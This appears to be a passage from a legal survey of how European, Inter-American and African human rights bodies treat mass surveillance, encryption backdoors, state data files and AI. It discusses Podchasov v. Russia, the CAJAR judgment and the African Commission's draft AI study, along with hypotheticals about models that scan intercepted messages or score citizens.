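The Court was much stricter when a state made companies store everyone's messages. Russian law required services such as the messaging app Telegram to keep the content of all messages for six months and the communications data for a year. It also required them to give the security services access and whatever was needed to decrypt messages.

In July 2017 the Federal Security Service (FSB) ordered Telegram to provide the means to decrypt messages from six phone numbers, whose users it suspected of terrorism-related activity. The six users had turned on "secret chats", which use end-to-end encryption, so only the sender and the recipient can read them. Telegram refused, saying it could comply only by building a backdoor that would weaken the encryption for all its users. A Moscow court fined it, and another ordered internet providers to block the app.

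Telegram user Anton Podchasov and 34 others challenged the order. Russian courts ruled that it did not affect their rights. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights disagreed, although Podchasov had no evidence that anyone had read his messages. People cannot know whether an agency has secretly looked at their data, so the existence of a law can be enough to give them victim status if it covers every user and offers no effective way to complain.

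In Podchasov v. Russia, the European Court of Human Rights held that the storage of the applicant's Telegram messages itself interfered with his private life, and that Russia was responsible because its law required Telegram to store them. The same reasoning would cover a law that forced AI companies to keep every chatbot conversation for the security services. The court called the interference "exceptionally wide-ranging and serious" because Russia had not limited the duty to any area, period or group of people. The FSB also had direct remote access to the stored messages and did not have to show Telegram a court order, so no outside check would stop an officer who had not obtained one.

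On encryption, the Court accepted that Telegram could not weaken secret chats for six people without weakening them for everyone, including people who posed no threat, and that criminals could use the same backdoor. It therefore found the duty to decrypt disproportionate, and concluded that general access to the content of messages without sufficient safeguards impaired "the very essence" of the right to private life. Verfassungsblog's *No Backdoor for Mass Surveillance* (2024) interprets this as a message to other European governments considering backdoors.

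The Podchasov ruling is strong but does not completely ban decryption. Russia offered nothing to contradict the technical evidence, and a government that could show a way to access only its targets' messages would have a better case. The judges noted calls for investigative methods that leave encryption intact. They did not examine Telegram's ordinary "cloud chats", which are not end-to-end encrypted.

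The judges in Podchasov did not decide whether a state could require an AI model on every phone to check messages before the app encrypts them. Such a model would leave the encryption itself intact, as a government would certainly point out. But the judges objected mainly that the measure before them would affect everyone indiscriminately, and so would a model on every phone. The Court also quoted a United Nations report's warning that general monitoring duties could push companies to seek access to messages before encryption.

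Two days after *Podchasov*, the Court found another violation over the retention of communications data in *Škoberne v. Slovenia* (IRIS Merlin). On 28 May 2024, it ruled on Polish surveillance law in *Pietrzak and Bychawska-Siniarska and Others v. Poland*. The applicants, a lawyer and four people from human rights groups, could not show that anyone had watched them, but the existence of the legislation was again enough for them to bring the case. The Court unanimously found three violations of Article 8, concerning secret surveillance by the police and intelligence services, the compulsory retention of everyone's communications data, and an anti-terrorism law that let the Internal Security Agency monitor foreigners for up to three months without a court's approval. Poland, unlike Russia, is still a party to the Convention, and the Committee of Ministers supervises its compliance.

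These rulings are a little hard to reconcile with *Big Brother Watch*. If a state may let an agency copy everything on a cable, it is not obvious why it may not require a company to store everything on its servers. The best explanation is probably how much was stored and for how long. British computers deleted most unselected messages within days, while Telegram had to keep the content of every message for six months.

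### Rulings in 2025 and 2026

The 2021 test appears to stand, since the European Court of Human Rights' list of recent private-life rulings includes none on bulk interception. Several of those rulings concern related powers and touch on some of the test's eight matters, but they do not replace the test.

The Italian tax case, *Ferrieri and Bonassisa v. Italy* (January 2026), involved transaction histories rather than intercepted communications, but an AI system could search such records for suspicious patterns. *Kanev and Bulgarian Helsinki Committee v. Bulgaria* (April 2026), about a secretive security agency, is relevant to review after the fact, and the Inter-American Court has faced a similar question over Colombian intelligence files. The Grand Chamber also considered the reuse of data in *Ships Waste Oil Collector B.V. v. the Netherlands* (April 2025), where the authorities took phone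 taps from unrelated criminal investigations and used them in competition proceedings.

### An AI model that reads everything

The Court has not decided a case in which an agency used a language model instead of selectors to search intercepted traffic. An agency might, for example, copy the traffic on a cable used by ten million people, then have the model read every message and list people who may be planning an attack.

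The government would probably argue that the model's work belongs to the filtering stage, which the Court described as mostly automated, and that serious interference begins only when an analyst opens a file. The Court's wording partly supports this, since it described the examination stage as the first time an analyst looks at the material. But the Court also said that safeguards must be strongest when an agency analyses information about a particular person, and such analysis does not require a human reader. It has also long held that automatic processing increases the need for safeguards. It would probably treat a model that judges what individuals have written as doing the analyst's job.

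| Matter | What carries over | What assumes search terms or a human analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds | The law must name the threats for which the agency may use the model | Nothing |
| Circumstances | Limits on which cables the agency may tap | Selectors no longer limit whose messages get read |
| Authorisation | An independent body approves the purpose and the cables | Approving categories of selectors |
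| Selection, examination and use | Written reasons before an official opens a message | Training and vetting of readers; the rule that an analyst must view a message before anyone reports on it |
| Sharing | Conditions on sending messages and reports abroad | Nothing, though the law should also cover lists and scores |
| Duration and deletion | Time limits for stored messages | Deleting the messages may not remove what a model trained on them has retained |
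| Supervision | Independent inspectors and full records | Interviewing analysts and checking their reasons |
| Later review | A tribunal that accepts complaints without notification | Nothing, if the tribunal can examine the model |

Authorisation needs the most rewriting to cover language models. The Court wanted the independent body to know the categories of selectors because selectors determine which messages an analyst can see. With a language model, that depends on its instructions, the behaviour it looks for and the score at which it flags someone. The body would need to see all three, and review them again whenever the agency changed them or replaced the model. An agency that reported only "AI analysis for counter-terrorism" would be too vague, as the British certificates were.

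The rule on strong selectors is harder to apply to a model that reads everything. The rule requires a second person to check the reasons for searching for an individual before the search takes place, but such a model does not start with a named individual, and it produces a name only after reading that person's messages. The check would have to move to the point where an official opens the flagged file or acts on it. This would still be useful, but it would not stop the model from analysing people's messages first.

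It would also be a great deal of work. Suppose that 100 of the ten million people are planning attacks, and that the model flags 90 of them and one in every thousand of the rest. The list would then contain about 10,000 innocent people and 90 plotters, so more than 99% of those on it would be innocent. Officials who had to approve thousands of names might soon approve them all. Pinto de Albuquerque pointed out that in 2016 the British minister refused only five requests for interception warrants, while 3,007 were granted. The eight matters do not include error rates, so the Court would have to bring them in through the requirement that each step be necessary and proportionate.

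Supervision might improve in one respect, because software can log every message it processes and every flag it raises, more completely than analysts record their own work. But British inspectors also read the analysts' reasons and interviewed them. A model can also produce a reason for each flag, but that reason may not be what led to the flag. Inspectors would need to test the model itself, for example by changing the language or the sender's name in a message and checking whether the score changed.

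The three judges who wanted firmer minimum safeguards proposed a rule that would exclude a system in which a model reads people's messages to find grounds for suspicion. Under that rule, an agency could inspect a person's messages only after it could show an objective observer that the person might be involved in activity against a specific national security interest, or in contact with people involved in it. The majority did not adopt the rule, so a government could defend such a system at Strasbourg if its law had strong enough safeguards.

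## Intelligence files in Colombia and the Inter-American Commission's work on AI

The European surveillance cases mostly concern how a state collects information. In *Caso Miembros de la Corporación Colectivo de Abogados "José Alvear Restrepo"* (2023), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights addressed the files a state keeps afterwards. It held that the American Convention gives people a right to see what the state has recorded about them, to correct it and sometimes to have it deleted. The case, usually called *CAJAR* after the initials of the Colombian lawyers' collective that brought it, did not involve AI. But governments build AI systems on their own databases, and *CAJAR* is the Court's fullest account of what those databases may contain and who may see them.

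### The files on the lawyers

CAJAR is a human rights organisation that has represented victims of political persecution since about 1980. During the 1990s the Colombian armed forces, the police and the Administrative Department of Security (DAS), an intelligence agency under the executive, compiled records on its members. From March 2003 to October 2005 a unit inside the DAS, Special Intelligence Group 3 (G3), gathered private information on the government's opponents in order to neutralise them. G3's members preferred not to keep minutes of their meetings, or left them unsigned. Colombian courts later called the unit a criminal enterprise.

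G3's main target in the collective was the lawyer Alirio Uribe Muñoz. Agents rented a flat opposite his home and wrote daily reports. They photographed his family, noted where his children studied, and took letters and a telephone book from the household rubbish. His file listed the restaurants he went to, his hobbies and his weaknesses, and included a psychological profile. The DAS also tapped the collective's phones and read its emails and faxes without a judge's authorisation, and looked into its members' finances and flights.

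Beyond surveillance, the agency's plans listed sabotage, threats and smears as methods, and one operation aimed to neutralise the influence of human rights groups at the Inter-American Court. State agents passed personal information about the lawyers to paramilitary groups, which put the lawyers' lives at risk. In May 2005 one of the lawyers, Soraya Gutiérrez Argüello, received a parcel containing a beheaded and partly burnt doll, with a note telling her not to sacrifice her lovely family. The Court inferred that DAS officials had sent the parcel or at least planned it. She moved house, and threats drove three other members of the lawyers' collective out of the country.

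Colombian courts convicted several former DAS officials, and the agency closed in 2011. Colombia argued that the regional court should therefore leave the surveillance claims to the national system, under the principle of subsidiarity. The judges rejected this objection. The convictions covered only the G3 years, and nobody seemed to have investigated the files from the 1990s.

The surveillance continued after Colombia passed an intelligence law, Law 1621, in 2013. In 2020 the press reported that army units were intercepting communications and keeping computer files on people, and prosecutors confirmed that two of the collective's lawyers were among the targets. When the Court asked for information about the investigation, Colombia refused because the material was secret. The Court held that the refusal could count only against the state, and treated the surveillance as arbitrary. Because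 prosecutors had already confirmed the surveillance, the Court did not have to infer it from circumstantial evidence, as the European Court did with the police's use of facial recognition in *Glukhin*. It relied on Colombia's refusal only in deciding whether the surveillance was lawful. A government that admitted to running an AI system but kept its workings secret would risk the same finding from the Inter-American Court.

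According to the Inter-American Commission's merits report, *Members of José Alvear Restrepo Lawyers' Collective (CCAJAR)* (2019), the petition in the case arrived in April 2001. The Commission finished that report in May 2019 and sent the case to the Court in July 2020, and the judges decided it more than twenty-two years after the petition. Most software that a government was using when a petition was filed would no longer be in use by then.

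### Deriving a right to informational self-determination

The American Convention, adopted in 1969, has no article on personal data, so the Court derived a right to control such data from three other articles. Article 11 protects private life and dignity, and the Court had already read it as protecting personal autonomy. It now reasoned that an autonomous person must be free to decide when, and how far, to reveal her private life, including her data. Article 13 protects freedom of expression, which since a Chilean case in 2006 has included a right to ask for information the state holds. Article 25 guarantees an effective remedy before a judge, so a person can go to court if the state refuses to tell her what it knows about her.

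The Court called this the right to informational self-determination. The name comes from a 1983 judgment on a census law by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, which the Inter-American judges quoted. The right is autonomous, so a state can violate it separately from the right to privacy, and the Court found that Colombia had violated both.

The Court listed eighteen states that already protected people's control over their data in their constitutions or statutes, which is every state it can judge except Haiti and Suriname. It also quoted high courts in eight countries, from Mexico to Argentina. Many Latin American countries have a special lawsuit for the purpose, called *habeas data*. These national laws and rulings weaken the objection that the judges invented a right no government had agreed to. Most judges in the region were already familiar with the right, but their governments now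 also owe it under a treaty.

A person can demand five things under the right:

- to know what data public bodies hold on her, where they got the data and how, what they use the data for, how long they will keep them, and whether and why they share them
- correction of data that are wrong, incomplete or out of date
- deletion, if the state collected or kept the data unlawfully or no longer has a reason to keep them, and if deletion would not damage other rights
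- to object to the processing of her data, where her particular situation means it would harm her or where the law provides for objections
- where possible, a copy in a machine-readable format that she can have sent elsewhere

States must provide a free, quick and effective procedure for such requests, with trained staff and fixed deadlines, and a court must be able to review a refusal. Jomary Ortegón Osorio, one of the lawyers whose emails the DAS intercepted, has since written an article on the right, *Derecho a la autodeterminación informativa* (2024).

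The Court added that the right applies to any public body and to private databases, but did not develop the point because the case was about intelligence services. Mendoza Iserte and Remolina Angarita, in *In a Landmark Judgment, The Inter-American Court of Human Rights*, quote this passage and call for stronger data protection laws and independent regulators across the region. The passage is only a hint for companies that train AI on people's data, since the Court would need another case to decide what a state must require of them.

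### What an intelligence agency may withhold

A spy agency cannot answer every request honestly without warning the people it has good reason to watch. The Court accepted this, but it did not accept that a document is secret simply because an intelligence agency holds it. A law must name the categories of secret information according to their content. The Court gave five examples that could qualify:

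- defence plans under way
- the capabilities or use of weapons and military communications
- measures against specific threats to the country, if they depend on secrecy
- the operations, sources and methods of intelligence services on national security matters
- information that foreign governments or international bodies supplied in confidence

The fourth category could cover nearly everything in an intelligence file, so the further conditions are important. The agency must show that withholding the data is suitable, necessary and proportionate in the particular case, so it may have to release part of a file. It must give written reasons and periodically review the secrecy. The judge who hears a challenge must be able to see the withheld material. A state also cannot use secrecy to keep information from those investigating human rights violations.

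The Court also restricted what goes into the files. It built on *Escher v. Brazil* (2009), a case about police in the state of Paraná who tapped the phones of organisations linked to landless farm workers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group that submitted a brief in *CAJAR* with three other organisations, explains that the Court held in *Escher* that the Convention protects the origin, time and duration of a call as well as its content.

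*CAJAR* extended the protection to newer technology. An agency needs a judge's approval before it intercepts messages, asks a company for someone's personal data, tracks a person online, locates a device or uses non-public databases to surveil particular people. The judge must give reasons, as *Escher* already required.

The Inter-American Court's requirement of judicial approval is stricter than the European rule in *Big Brother Watch*, under which the body that authorises bulk interception need not be a court. But the Inter-American ruling mainly concerns the surveillance of particular people, and EFF regretted that the judges neither distinguished this from mass surveillance nor condemned mass surveillance. In the Americas, copying all the traffic on a cable would therefore need a judge's approval, but it is unclear whether the judge would have to refuse.

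### The order to change Colombian law

The Court ordered Colombia to do a great deal more than pay compensation. The main measures were:

- to clean up the old files of the DAS, the police and military intelligence, so that people can see the data on them and have them corrected or deleted
- to investigate the threats, and the surveillance of the 1990s
- to apologise publicly and offer the victims psychological treatment
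- to create a fund of $500,000, topped up every year, to protect human rights defenders in danger
- to collect and publish figures on violence against defenders
- to train intelligence staff in the Court's standards and revise the agencies' manuals
- to produce a documentary and establish a national day for human rights defenders

The Court also ordered Colombia to amend Law 1621 and a 2017 decree on purging intelligence files to meet the Court's standards, and to adopt rules that let people see and control the data in those files. Until the new rules are in place, officials must apply the judgment directly to any request they receive. The Court based this duty on conventionality control, through which the ruling also affects judges in other countries.

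According to EFF, the amended law must define the legitimate purposes of intelligence work, whom the agencies may target, how much suspicion they need and how long surveillance may last. Agencies must also keep a record of every step, including logs of access to electronic systems. Such logs would have made Nikolay Glukhin's complaint much easier to prove.

The vote on amending the law was four to one. Judge Patricia Pérez Goldberg agreed that the region needed standards for intelligence work, but thought the Court should not have reviewed Law 1621 and the decree in this case. She also cited the European Court's view that democracies facing espionage and terrorism must be able to carry out secret surveillance. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights (2024) notified the parties of the judgment on 18 March 2024, so the two years it allowed for amending the law ended on 18 March 2026.

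### AI built on state files

An example helps show how much of this applies to AI. Suppose an interior ministry combines police, tax and health records and trains a model on them to score how likely each adult is to organise a violent protest. The intelligence service then uses the scores to decide whom to watch.

The ministry would first need a law passed by the legislature. The DAS had operated under presidential decrees, which the Court found too vague and the wrong kind of instrument, because only a legislature can authorise such interference. The law would have to state why the service keeps files, what kinds of data they may contain and how it may use them. A ministerial order setting up an AI unit would not be enough.

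Reusing the records would also be a problem, because authorities must use data in keeping with the purpose for which they collected them. Hospitals do not record diagnoses to help predict protests, and the Court requires extra protection for sensitive data, including health data.

The ban on discrimination offers limited protection. Agencies may not, in principle, keep records on people *exclusively* because of characteristics such as race or political opinion. But a model that combines hundreds of facts about a person never relies exclusively on one of them, even if several together reveal how that person votes.

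Someone with a high score could ask to see it. The Court's definition of personal data includes numerical information about a person's economic or social identity, which seems to cover a score attached to a name. The DAS files also contained inferences, such as psychological profiles, and the Court did not treat those differently from addresses or phone numbers.

Correcting the score would be harder. An official can check an address, but a score of 0.8 is a prediction, and she could not prove it wrong by showing that she has never organised a riot. She could have errors in the underlying records corrected and ask the ministry to recalculate the score. Deletion is no simpler, because erasing her records would not remove their effect on the trained model. The Court was dealing with archives and had no reason to consider whether an agency would then have to retrain the model.

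The largest gap in the Court's rules concerns decisions made entirely by software. When it listed people's rights over their data, the Court cited Articles 20 and 21 of the European Union's data protection regulation, which cover data portability and the right to object, but not Article 22, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. It also did not require human review of automated decisions or set standards for accuracy and bias. Under its rules, a person could find out that the state had used her data to score her, but not necessarily how the model reached the score.

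Another passage may partly fill this gap. The Court said that due process binds any authority whose decisions can affect a person's rights, and that a refusal to disclose data must therefore come with adequate reasons. The same principle ought to apply to a welfare office that stops someone's payments because of a fraud score, and saying that the system flagged them is hardly a reason. A lawyer would probably do better to start with this duty than with the right to informational self-determination, since the duty covers every public authority, while the Court confined its detailed data rules to intelligence services.

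### The Commission's hearing and consultation

The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights has addressed AI more directly than the Court. On 7 March 2025, during its 192nd session, it held a regional hearing on AI and human rights. The Commission uses such hearings to examine a problem across several countries, without a defendant or a verdict. TEDIC, a Paraguayan digital rights group, contributed to the session. Its account, *Artificial intelligence and human rights*, lists commissioners Stuardo Ralón, Carlos Bernal and Gloria de Mees as participants, along with Pedro Vaca, the Commission's Special Rapporteur for Freedom of Expression. Participants discussed the risks of AI and the measures needed to develop it responsibly.

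ARTICLE 19 and EFF (2025) made a submission on the Inter-American standards that apply when states use algorithms. EFF had been following proposals to regulate AI in Latin America, as well as the use of AI for sensitive purposes. If existing rights already govern a state's algorithms, a person harmed by one can bring a petition now, without waiting for a treaty or a new law on AI.

A year later the Special Rapporteur ran a written consultation on the impact of AI on human rights in the Americas, to help develop standards. The questionnaire began with how the region's governments use AI. *Cuestionario de consulta sobre el impacto de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026), the response from the Latin American organisation Derechos Digitales, addressed that subject first. R3D, a Mexican group, supplied evidence on how the Mexican state uses and regulates AI, and proposed ways of analysing the effects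 on free expression together with those on other rights. CELE, a research centre on free expression in Buenos Aires, also responded with *Contribución del Centro de Estudios en Libertad de Expresión a la Consulta* (2026).

These groups all work on digital rights or free expression, so they were likely to focus on the dangers. A finance ministry would probably stress the benefit money its software saves from fraud, and a police force would stress the suspects its software finds. The Commission will need to answer those arguments if it wants governments to follow its standards. It can do so with the *CAJAR* test of suitability, necessity and proportionality, which requires a government to show that the software works and that a less intrusive method would not work as well.

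A report by the Commission or its Special Rapporteur is soft law. It can guide the interpretation of the Convention, but a state does not break a legal obligation merely by ignoring it. National judges may cite it, though conventionality control does not oblige them to follow it.

Such reports can still become binding law, as *CAJAR* shows. The Court took its definition of personal data, and much of its list of what people may demand, from privacy principles drawn up by a legal committee of the Organization of American States. It also cited the Special Rapporteur's earlier work, including a 2017 report on internet standards and a 2020 report on national security and access to information. None of these texts bound Colombia, but the judgment does.

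If the Special Rapporteur recommended that an official review every automated refusal of a welfare benefit, a government could at first disregard the recommendation. But if the case of someone who had lost her benefits later reached the Court, the judges could use the recommendation to interpret her right to due process, and the government would have to obey a ruling in her favour.

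## The African Commission's AI study and West African rulings on internet shutdowns

The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights (ACHPR) took up AI four years before the Inter-American Commission held its hearing and has written far more on the subject, but its texts are soft law. Binding African rulings on digital technology have come from a West African court, which has ruled against governments that shut down the internet or blocked a social media platform.

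### Resolution 473

The Commission's work on AI began in 2021 with its *Resolution on the need to undertake a Study*, usually called Resolution 473. The commissioners were worried about deepfakes, algorithms that remove online evidence of human rights abuses, and the use of AI in policing, border control and elections. They also noted that AI companies significantly affected rights in Africa, but that no comprehensive framework made the companies respect those rights.

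The African Commission called on states to make the development and use of AI compatible with the African Charter and to adapt imported systems to African needs. It also wanted decisions made with AI to be easy for the people affected to understand, which goes further than the Inter-American Court did in *CAJAR*. It asked the African Union to develop regional rules.

In the broadest paragraph, the commissioners wrote that all AI with "far reaching consequences for humans" must remain under "meaningful human control", and that the law should recognise this as a human rights principle. Read literally, the paragraph covers a model that allocates hospital beds as well as an armed drone. But the commissioners defined neither phrase, and they only appealed to states to comply.

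### The draft study

In the resolution, the Commission also promised a study. Commissioner Solomon Ayele Dersso led the work, with technical help from the law professor Thompson Chengeta, and the Commission discussed early versions at workshops in Nairobi and Kigali in 2024. In April 2025 it published a draft for comment, the ACHPR's *Study on human and peoples' rights and artificial intelligence* (2025). The draft goes through the Charter right by right, from dignity and fair trial to the environment, and then discusses regulation.

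The Commission does not seem to have adopted a final version. After each session it issues a communiqué listing the documents it adopted, and the study appears in none of the six issued from May 2025 (ACHPR, *Final Communiqué of the 83rd Ordinary Session*, 2025) to the end of July 2026 (ACHPR, 2026). Another session ended in Dakar on 21 October (APAnews, *African Human Rights Commission Session ends in Dakar*, 2026), so the commissioners may have adopted it since. They have finished other studies in the meantime, including one on climate change.

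The study's main legal claim is that states already have binding duties on AI. The Charter obliges its parties to respect, protect and fulfil the rights in it, whatever technology they use. A ministry that buys biased hiring software is therefore subject to the same ban on discrimination as a ministry whose officials reject applicants because of their ethnic group. The European Court took the same approach to facial recognition in *Glukhin*.

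The Charter also gives rights to peoples, including rights to development, peace and their natural resources, which the European and American Conventions do not. The Commission's study applies these rights to the minerals that AI hardware needs and to Africans' data. For example, a health ministry might give a foreign company millions of hospital scans to train a diagnostic model, and the country might get no money and no access to the model. If the company has removed the patients' names, perhaps no individual patient has a strong privacy complaint. The country's people as a whole could still argue that the ministry gave away something that belonged to them.

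This is the most original and least tested part of the study. The Charter protects a people's "wealth and natural resources", and the governments that adopted it in 1981 were presumably thinking of oil, copper and land. No African court has decided whether the phrase also covers data.

The drafters also think existing law leaves gaps. Africa has no comprehensive law on AI, and its data protection laws are scattered and cover only part of the subject. The drafters see a particular problem where software makes decisions that the law expected a person to make. For example, a judge who refuses bail must normally give reasons, but the law may not specify whether the defendant can challenge a risk score that influenced the judge.

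The International Center for Not-for-Profit Law, which works on the legal freedoms of civil society groups, commented on the draft with four African organisations. Their *Comments and Input* objects that the drafters never closely examined how existing laws deal with AI. Some gaps might need a new law, while others might need only an amendment or better enforcement. The criticism is fair, because a country whose data protection law already covers police databases may gain little from an AI law if nobody enforces the data protection law.

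ICNL also found too few African examples in the chapters on civil and political rights, although authorities in South Africa, Kenya and Uganda had tried out AI in elections or in policing assemblies. It thought the draft was weak on privacy and wanted the Commission to tell governments to stop using facial recognition until they had comprehensive safeguards. It added that the chapter on association and assembly discusses only assembly, leaving out, for instance, a government's use of AI to track its critics' funding.

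### Using individual duties against companies

Articles 27 to 29 of the African Charter impose duties on individuals, such as respecting others without discrimination and exercising their own rights with due regard for collective security. The Commission's AI study argues that these duties can also bind technology developers, "including legal persons", which would cover companies. A firm that sold a discriminatory system might then itself breach the Charter, whereas the European and American Conventions bind only states.

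The argument has several weaknesses. The Charter addresses these duties to individuals, and it is not obvious that a corporation counts as one. The duties are also vague. Even if they bind companies, the complaint procedures of the Commission and the African Court are for cases against states, so a victim could not use them against a company.

Relying on these duties is also risky. The drafters mention a duty not to jeopardise national security, which a government could use against a developer whose app helped protesters organise, or against the protesters themselves.

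The better-established way to apply human rights law to a company is through the state. In 2001 the African Commission decided a complaint from the Social and Economic Rights Action Center (SERAC) about oil pollution in Nigeria's Ogoniland. It held that a state must take reasonable measures to prevent pollution, and that Nigeria had failed to protect the Ogoni people from the oil companies. The African Court took a similar approach in a case about toxic waste from the ship *Probo Koala*. A lawyer could use the same reasoning against a government that knew a lender's model was rejecting applicants from one region and did nothing.

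The drafters also cite standards such as the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which companies should respect rights and provide remedies for harm. These standards are clearer about what a company should do than the Charter's individual duties are, but they are not binding.

### From declarations to a treaty

The African Commission's AI study recommends that African institutions move towards binding rules in stages. The Commission would first issue two declarations, one on civilian AI and one on military AI. It would then write a model law, which parliaments could adapt to their own legal systems. The Commission has already adopted instruments of both kinds, a model law on access to information in 2013 and a declaration on freedom of expression in 2019.

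The last stage would be an African framework convention on AI and human rights. A framework convention is a treaty that sets general duties and leaves the details to later agreements, as the United Nations climate convention of 1992 did with the Kyoto Protocol. The drafters think this suits a fast-changing technology, because states could agree on principles first and add protocols on subjects such as automated decisions once they understood the problem better. Of these texts, only the convention would be binding, and only on states that ratified it.

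Other recommendations would not need a treaty. The Commission could appoint a special rapporteur on AI to investigate violations, and a working group of lawyers, technologists and ethicists. States should assess the effects of AI on human rights before using it, and set up independent regulators that can enforce the rules. Developers should make similar assessments before release and give people a way to complain.

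ICNL's main objection to this plan is that the Commission cannot adopt a convention, while the draft has little on how the Commission could use its existing powers. The Commission could, for example, question governments about AI when they submit their periodic reports on the Charter, but that would reach few governments at present. According to the ACHPR's *Final Communiqué of the 87th Ordinary Session* (2026), seven states were up to date with their reports in May 2026, eighteen had more than three overdue, and six had never submitted one.

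The Commission could apply the draft's reasoning to an individual complaint about a welfare algorithm or a police camera system without waiting for a declaration. Its ruling would be more pointed than a declaration because it could find that a specific state had violated the Charter, though it would still not be a court judgment.

### Human control over weapons

The Commission's clearest rule on AI predates Resolution 473. It appears in General Comment No. 3, the Commission's 2015 interpretation of the right to life in Article 4 of the Charter. In paragraph 35, on new weapons, the Commission wrote that any machine autonomy in selecting human targets or using force should be subject to meaningful human control. The AI study's drafters state that the Commission was the first regional intergovernmental human rights body to endorse this idea.

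The same paragraph sets a second condition, which armies may find harder to meet. States should consider using new weapons such as remote-controlled aircraft in hostilities only if they strengthen the protection of the right to life of "those affected". If that phrase means civilians near the target, an army could try to show that a drone kills fewer of them than artillery would. If it also includes the people the army is aiming at, few weapons would meet the condition.

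The paragraph does not define meaningful control. Suppose an army's drone identifies fighters by the way they move and fires unless an officer cancels the strike within ten seconds. An officer watching one drone on a clear screen may really be deciding whether to strike, but an officer supervising forty drones probably is not, even though both can cancel a strike. The Commission would have to work out how much time and information a person needs, and whether someone must approve each strike or only the mission.

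A general comment is soft law, and this one uses "should", but the article it interprets is binding. If an autonomous drone killed a farmer, his family could argue before the Commission that the killing was arbitrary because no human had decided on it. The government could reply that it had never agreed to such a rule. The family could partly answer this by citing Resolution 473, which quotes what the African Group of states told a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons in 2018. The group called it "inhumane, abhorrent, repugnant" for humans to give up control to machines. That statement did not bind the governments either, but they would find it awkward to explain away.

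In 2025 the Commission went beyond weapons that choose their own targets and gave the United Nations its views on military AI in general, in *Submission of the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights' Focal Point* (Dersso, 2025). Dersso relied on Article 23 of the Charter, which gives all peoples a right to national and international peace and security. In his view, this right forbids states to attack each other and also requires them to make sure that AI systems do not contribute to conflict.

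Dersso also wanted redress for victims, accountability for institutions and individuals, and transparency about how states develop, use and transfer military AI. He pointed out that human rights standards still apply when fighting is too limited to count as an armed conflict under the laws of war. Those standards would cover a police operation against an armed gang. He also addressed the supply of minerals, since military AI depends on cobalt, lithium and rare earths, and mining has fuelled conflict in parts of Africa.

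The duty he draws from Article 23 is so broad that it is hard to tell when a state would have broken it, since almost any military purchase can contribute to conflict. Paragraph 35 is much narrower, but a lawyer could apply it to a particular weapon and death.

### Guidance on data and platforms

In 2024 the Commission also decided to add a section on data to its guidelines for state reports on economic, social and cultural rights, and to study digital violence against women. It later extended the deadline for that study. In early 2026 it reviewed draft guidelines on data access as a means of advancing human rights, according to the ACHPR's *Final Communiqué of the 86th Ordinary Session* (2026).

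Two resolutions from March 2025 concern technology companies. The ACHPR's *Resolution on developing Guidelines to assist States monitor technology companies* (2025), No. 630, is about independent fact-checking of what people read online. Ainembabazi, writing for the digital rights group CIPESA, explains that it asks the Commission's Special Rapporteur on Freedom of Expression to draft the guidelines, which should help states, regulators and civil society hold the companies accountable. The ACHPR's *Resolution on working towards the assessment of public interest content* (2025), No. 631, asks the same rapporteur to consult people across Africa and write guidelines on public interest content for platforms.

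The Commission reviewed drafts of both sets of guidelines in July 2026. They matter for AI because chatbots and recommendation systems increasingly determine what people see, and Resolution 473 had already raised the problem of manipulated media. But guidelines that encourage states to monitor companies could also help a government suppress criticism. That risk would depend largely on whether the fact-checkers were really independent of the state, as Resolution 630 requires.

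### Other treaties at the African Court

The African Court can apply a wider range of treaties than the other two regional courts. Its founding protocol allows it to apply the African Charter and any other relevant human rights treaty that the state in question has ratified. The European Court can find violations only of the European Convention and its protocols.

This matters for AI because the African Charter has no express right to privacy, the basis of most European rulings in this field. ICNL notes that the Commission has repeatedly found privacy to be implied in other Charter rights, such as freedom of expression. The Court does not have to depend on that reading, because nearly all African states have ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty whose Article 17 forbids arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy.

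The Court used this power in 2014, when it found that Burkina Faso had violated both the Charter and the Covenant by imprisoning the journalist Lohé Issa Konaté for defaming a prosecutor. A Malawian whom the police had identified with facial recognition could similarly bring a privacy complaint under the Covenant and ask the judges to follow the reasoning in *Glukhin*.

The Malabo Convention, an African Union treaty on cyber security and personal data, might be even more useful. It came into force in 2023 and restricts decisions that significantly affect people and are based solely on automated processing of their personal data. The Inter-American Court did not include such a rule in *CAJAR*. Ghana has ratified the Convention and still lets individuals go to the African Court, so someone in Accra who lost a state benefit because of a fraud score could try to rely on the Convention there.

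An applicant would first have to persuade the judges that the Malabo Convention is a human rights treaty. In a 2016 case about Côte d'Ivoire's electoral commission, the African Court looked at whether a treaty gives rights to individuals or groups, or imposes duties on states so that people can enjoy those rights. The applicant would have a good argument because the Malabo Convention lets people see and correct their data, though its chapters on electronic commerce and cybercrime would help the government argue otherwise.

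### An advisory opinion through the Pan African Lawyers Union

An advisory opinion needs no victim or defendant, and it can deal with other relevant human rights treaties as well as the Charter. Of the African organisations allowed to request one, the Pan African Lawyers Union (PALU) has had the most success.

In May 2025 PALU and several partner organisations asked the Court what African states must do about climate change. Mastaki explains in *Africa in Search of Global Climate Justice?* that the request relies mainly on Article 24 of the Charter, the right of peoples to a satisfactory environment, together with the rights to life, health and development. The request covers cutting emissions, adapting to a hotter climate, protecting vulnerable groups and cooperating with the countries that caused most of the warming.

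The part about companies would be easiest to adapt to AI. PALU argues that states must set binding standards for companies whose activities could significantly affect the climate. Companies would have to assess the impact of their projects, the state would have to regulate them based on the results, and people would need an effective way to complain. A request about AI could ask nearly the same questions, with a human rights assessment in place of the environmental one.

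Mastaki points out that the Court cannot impose duties on the big emitters outside Africa. It would have the same difficulty with American and Chinese AI developers, but it could still specify what African governments must require of foreign companies that sell AI to their ministries or offer it to their citizens.

The climate request was still pending at the end of November 2026, when it was not on the African Court's list of completed advisory proceedings. In October 2025 the Court gave African Union states 90 days to send observations. It later moved the deadline for observations, and for outside groups to ask to take part, to 30 March 2026, according to its notice on *Advisory Opinion No. 001/2025*. The Inter-American Court gave its climate opinion in July 2025.

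That list, the African Court's *Finalised Advisory* page, shows how hard the route is for most NGOs. Of its eleven entries for NGO requests, only two, both from PALU, ended in an opinion, and the Court struck out the other nine. PALU waited thirteen months for an opinion on elections during the Covid-19 pandemic and more than two and a half years for one on vagrancy laws. The Court concluded that vagrancy laws were incompatible with the Charter and that states must amend or repeal them. An opinion on AI could be just as concrete, for instance about laws that let the police use facial recognition without limits.

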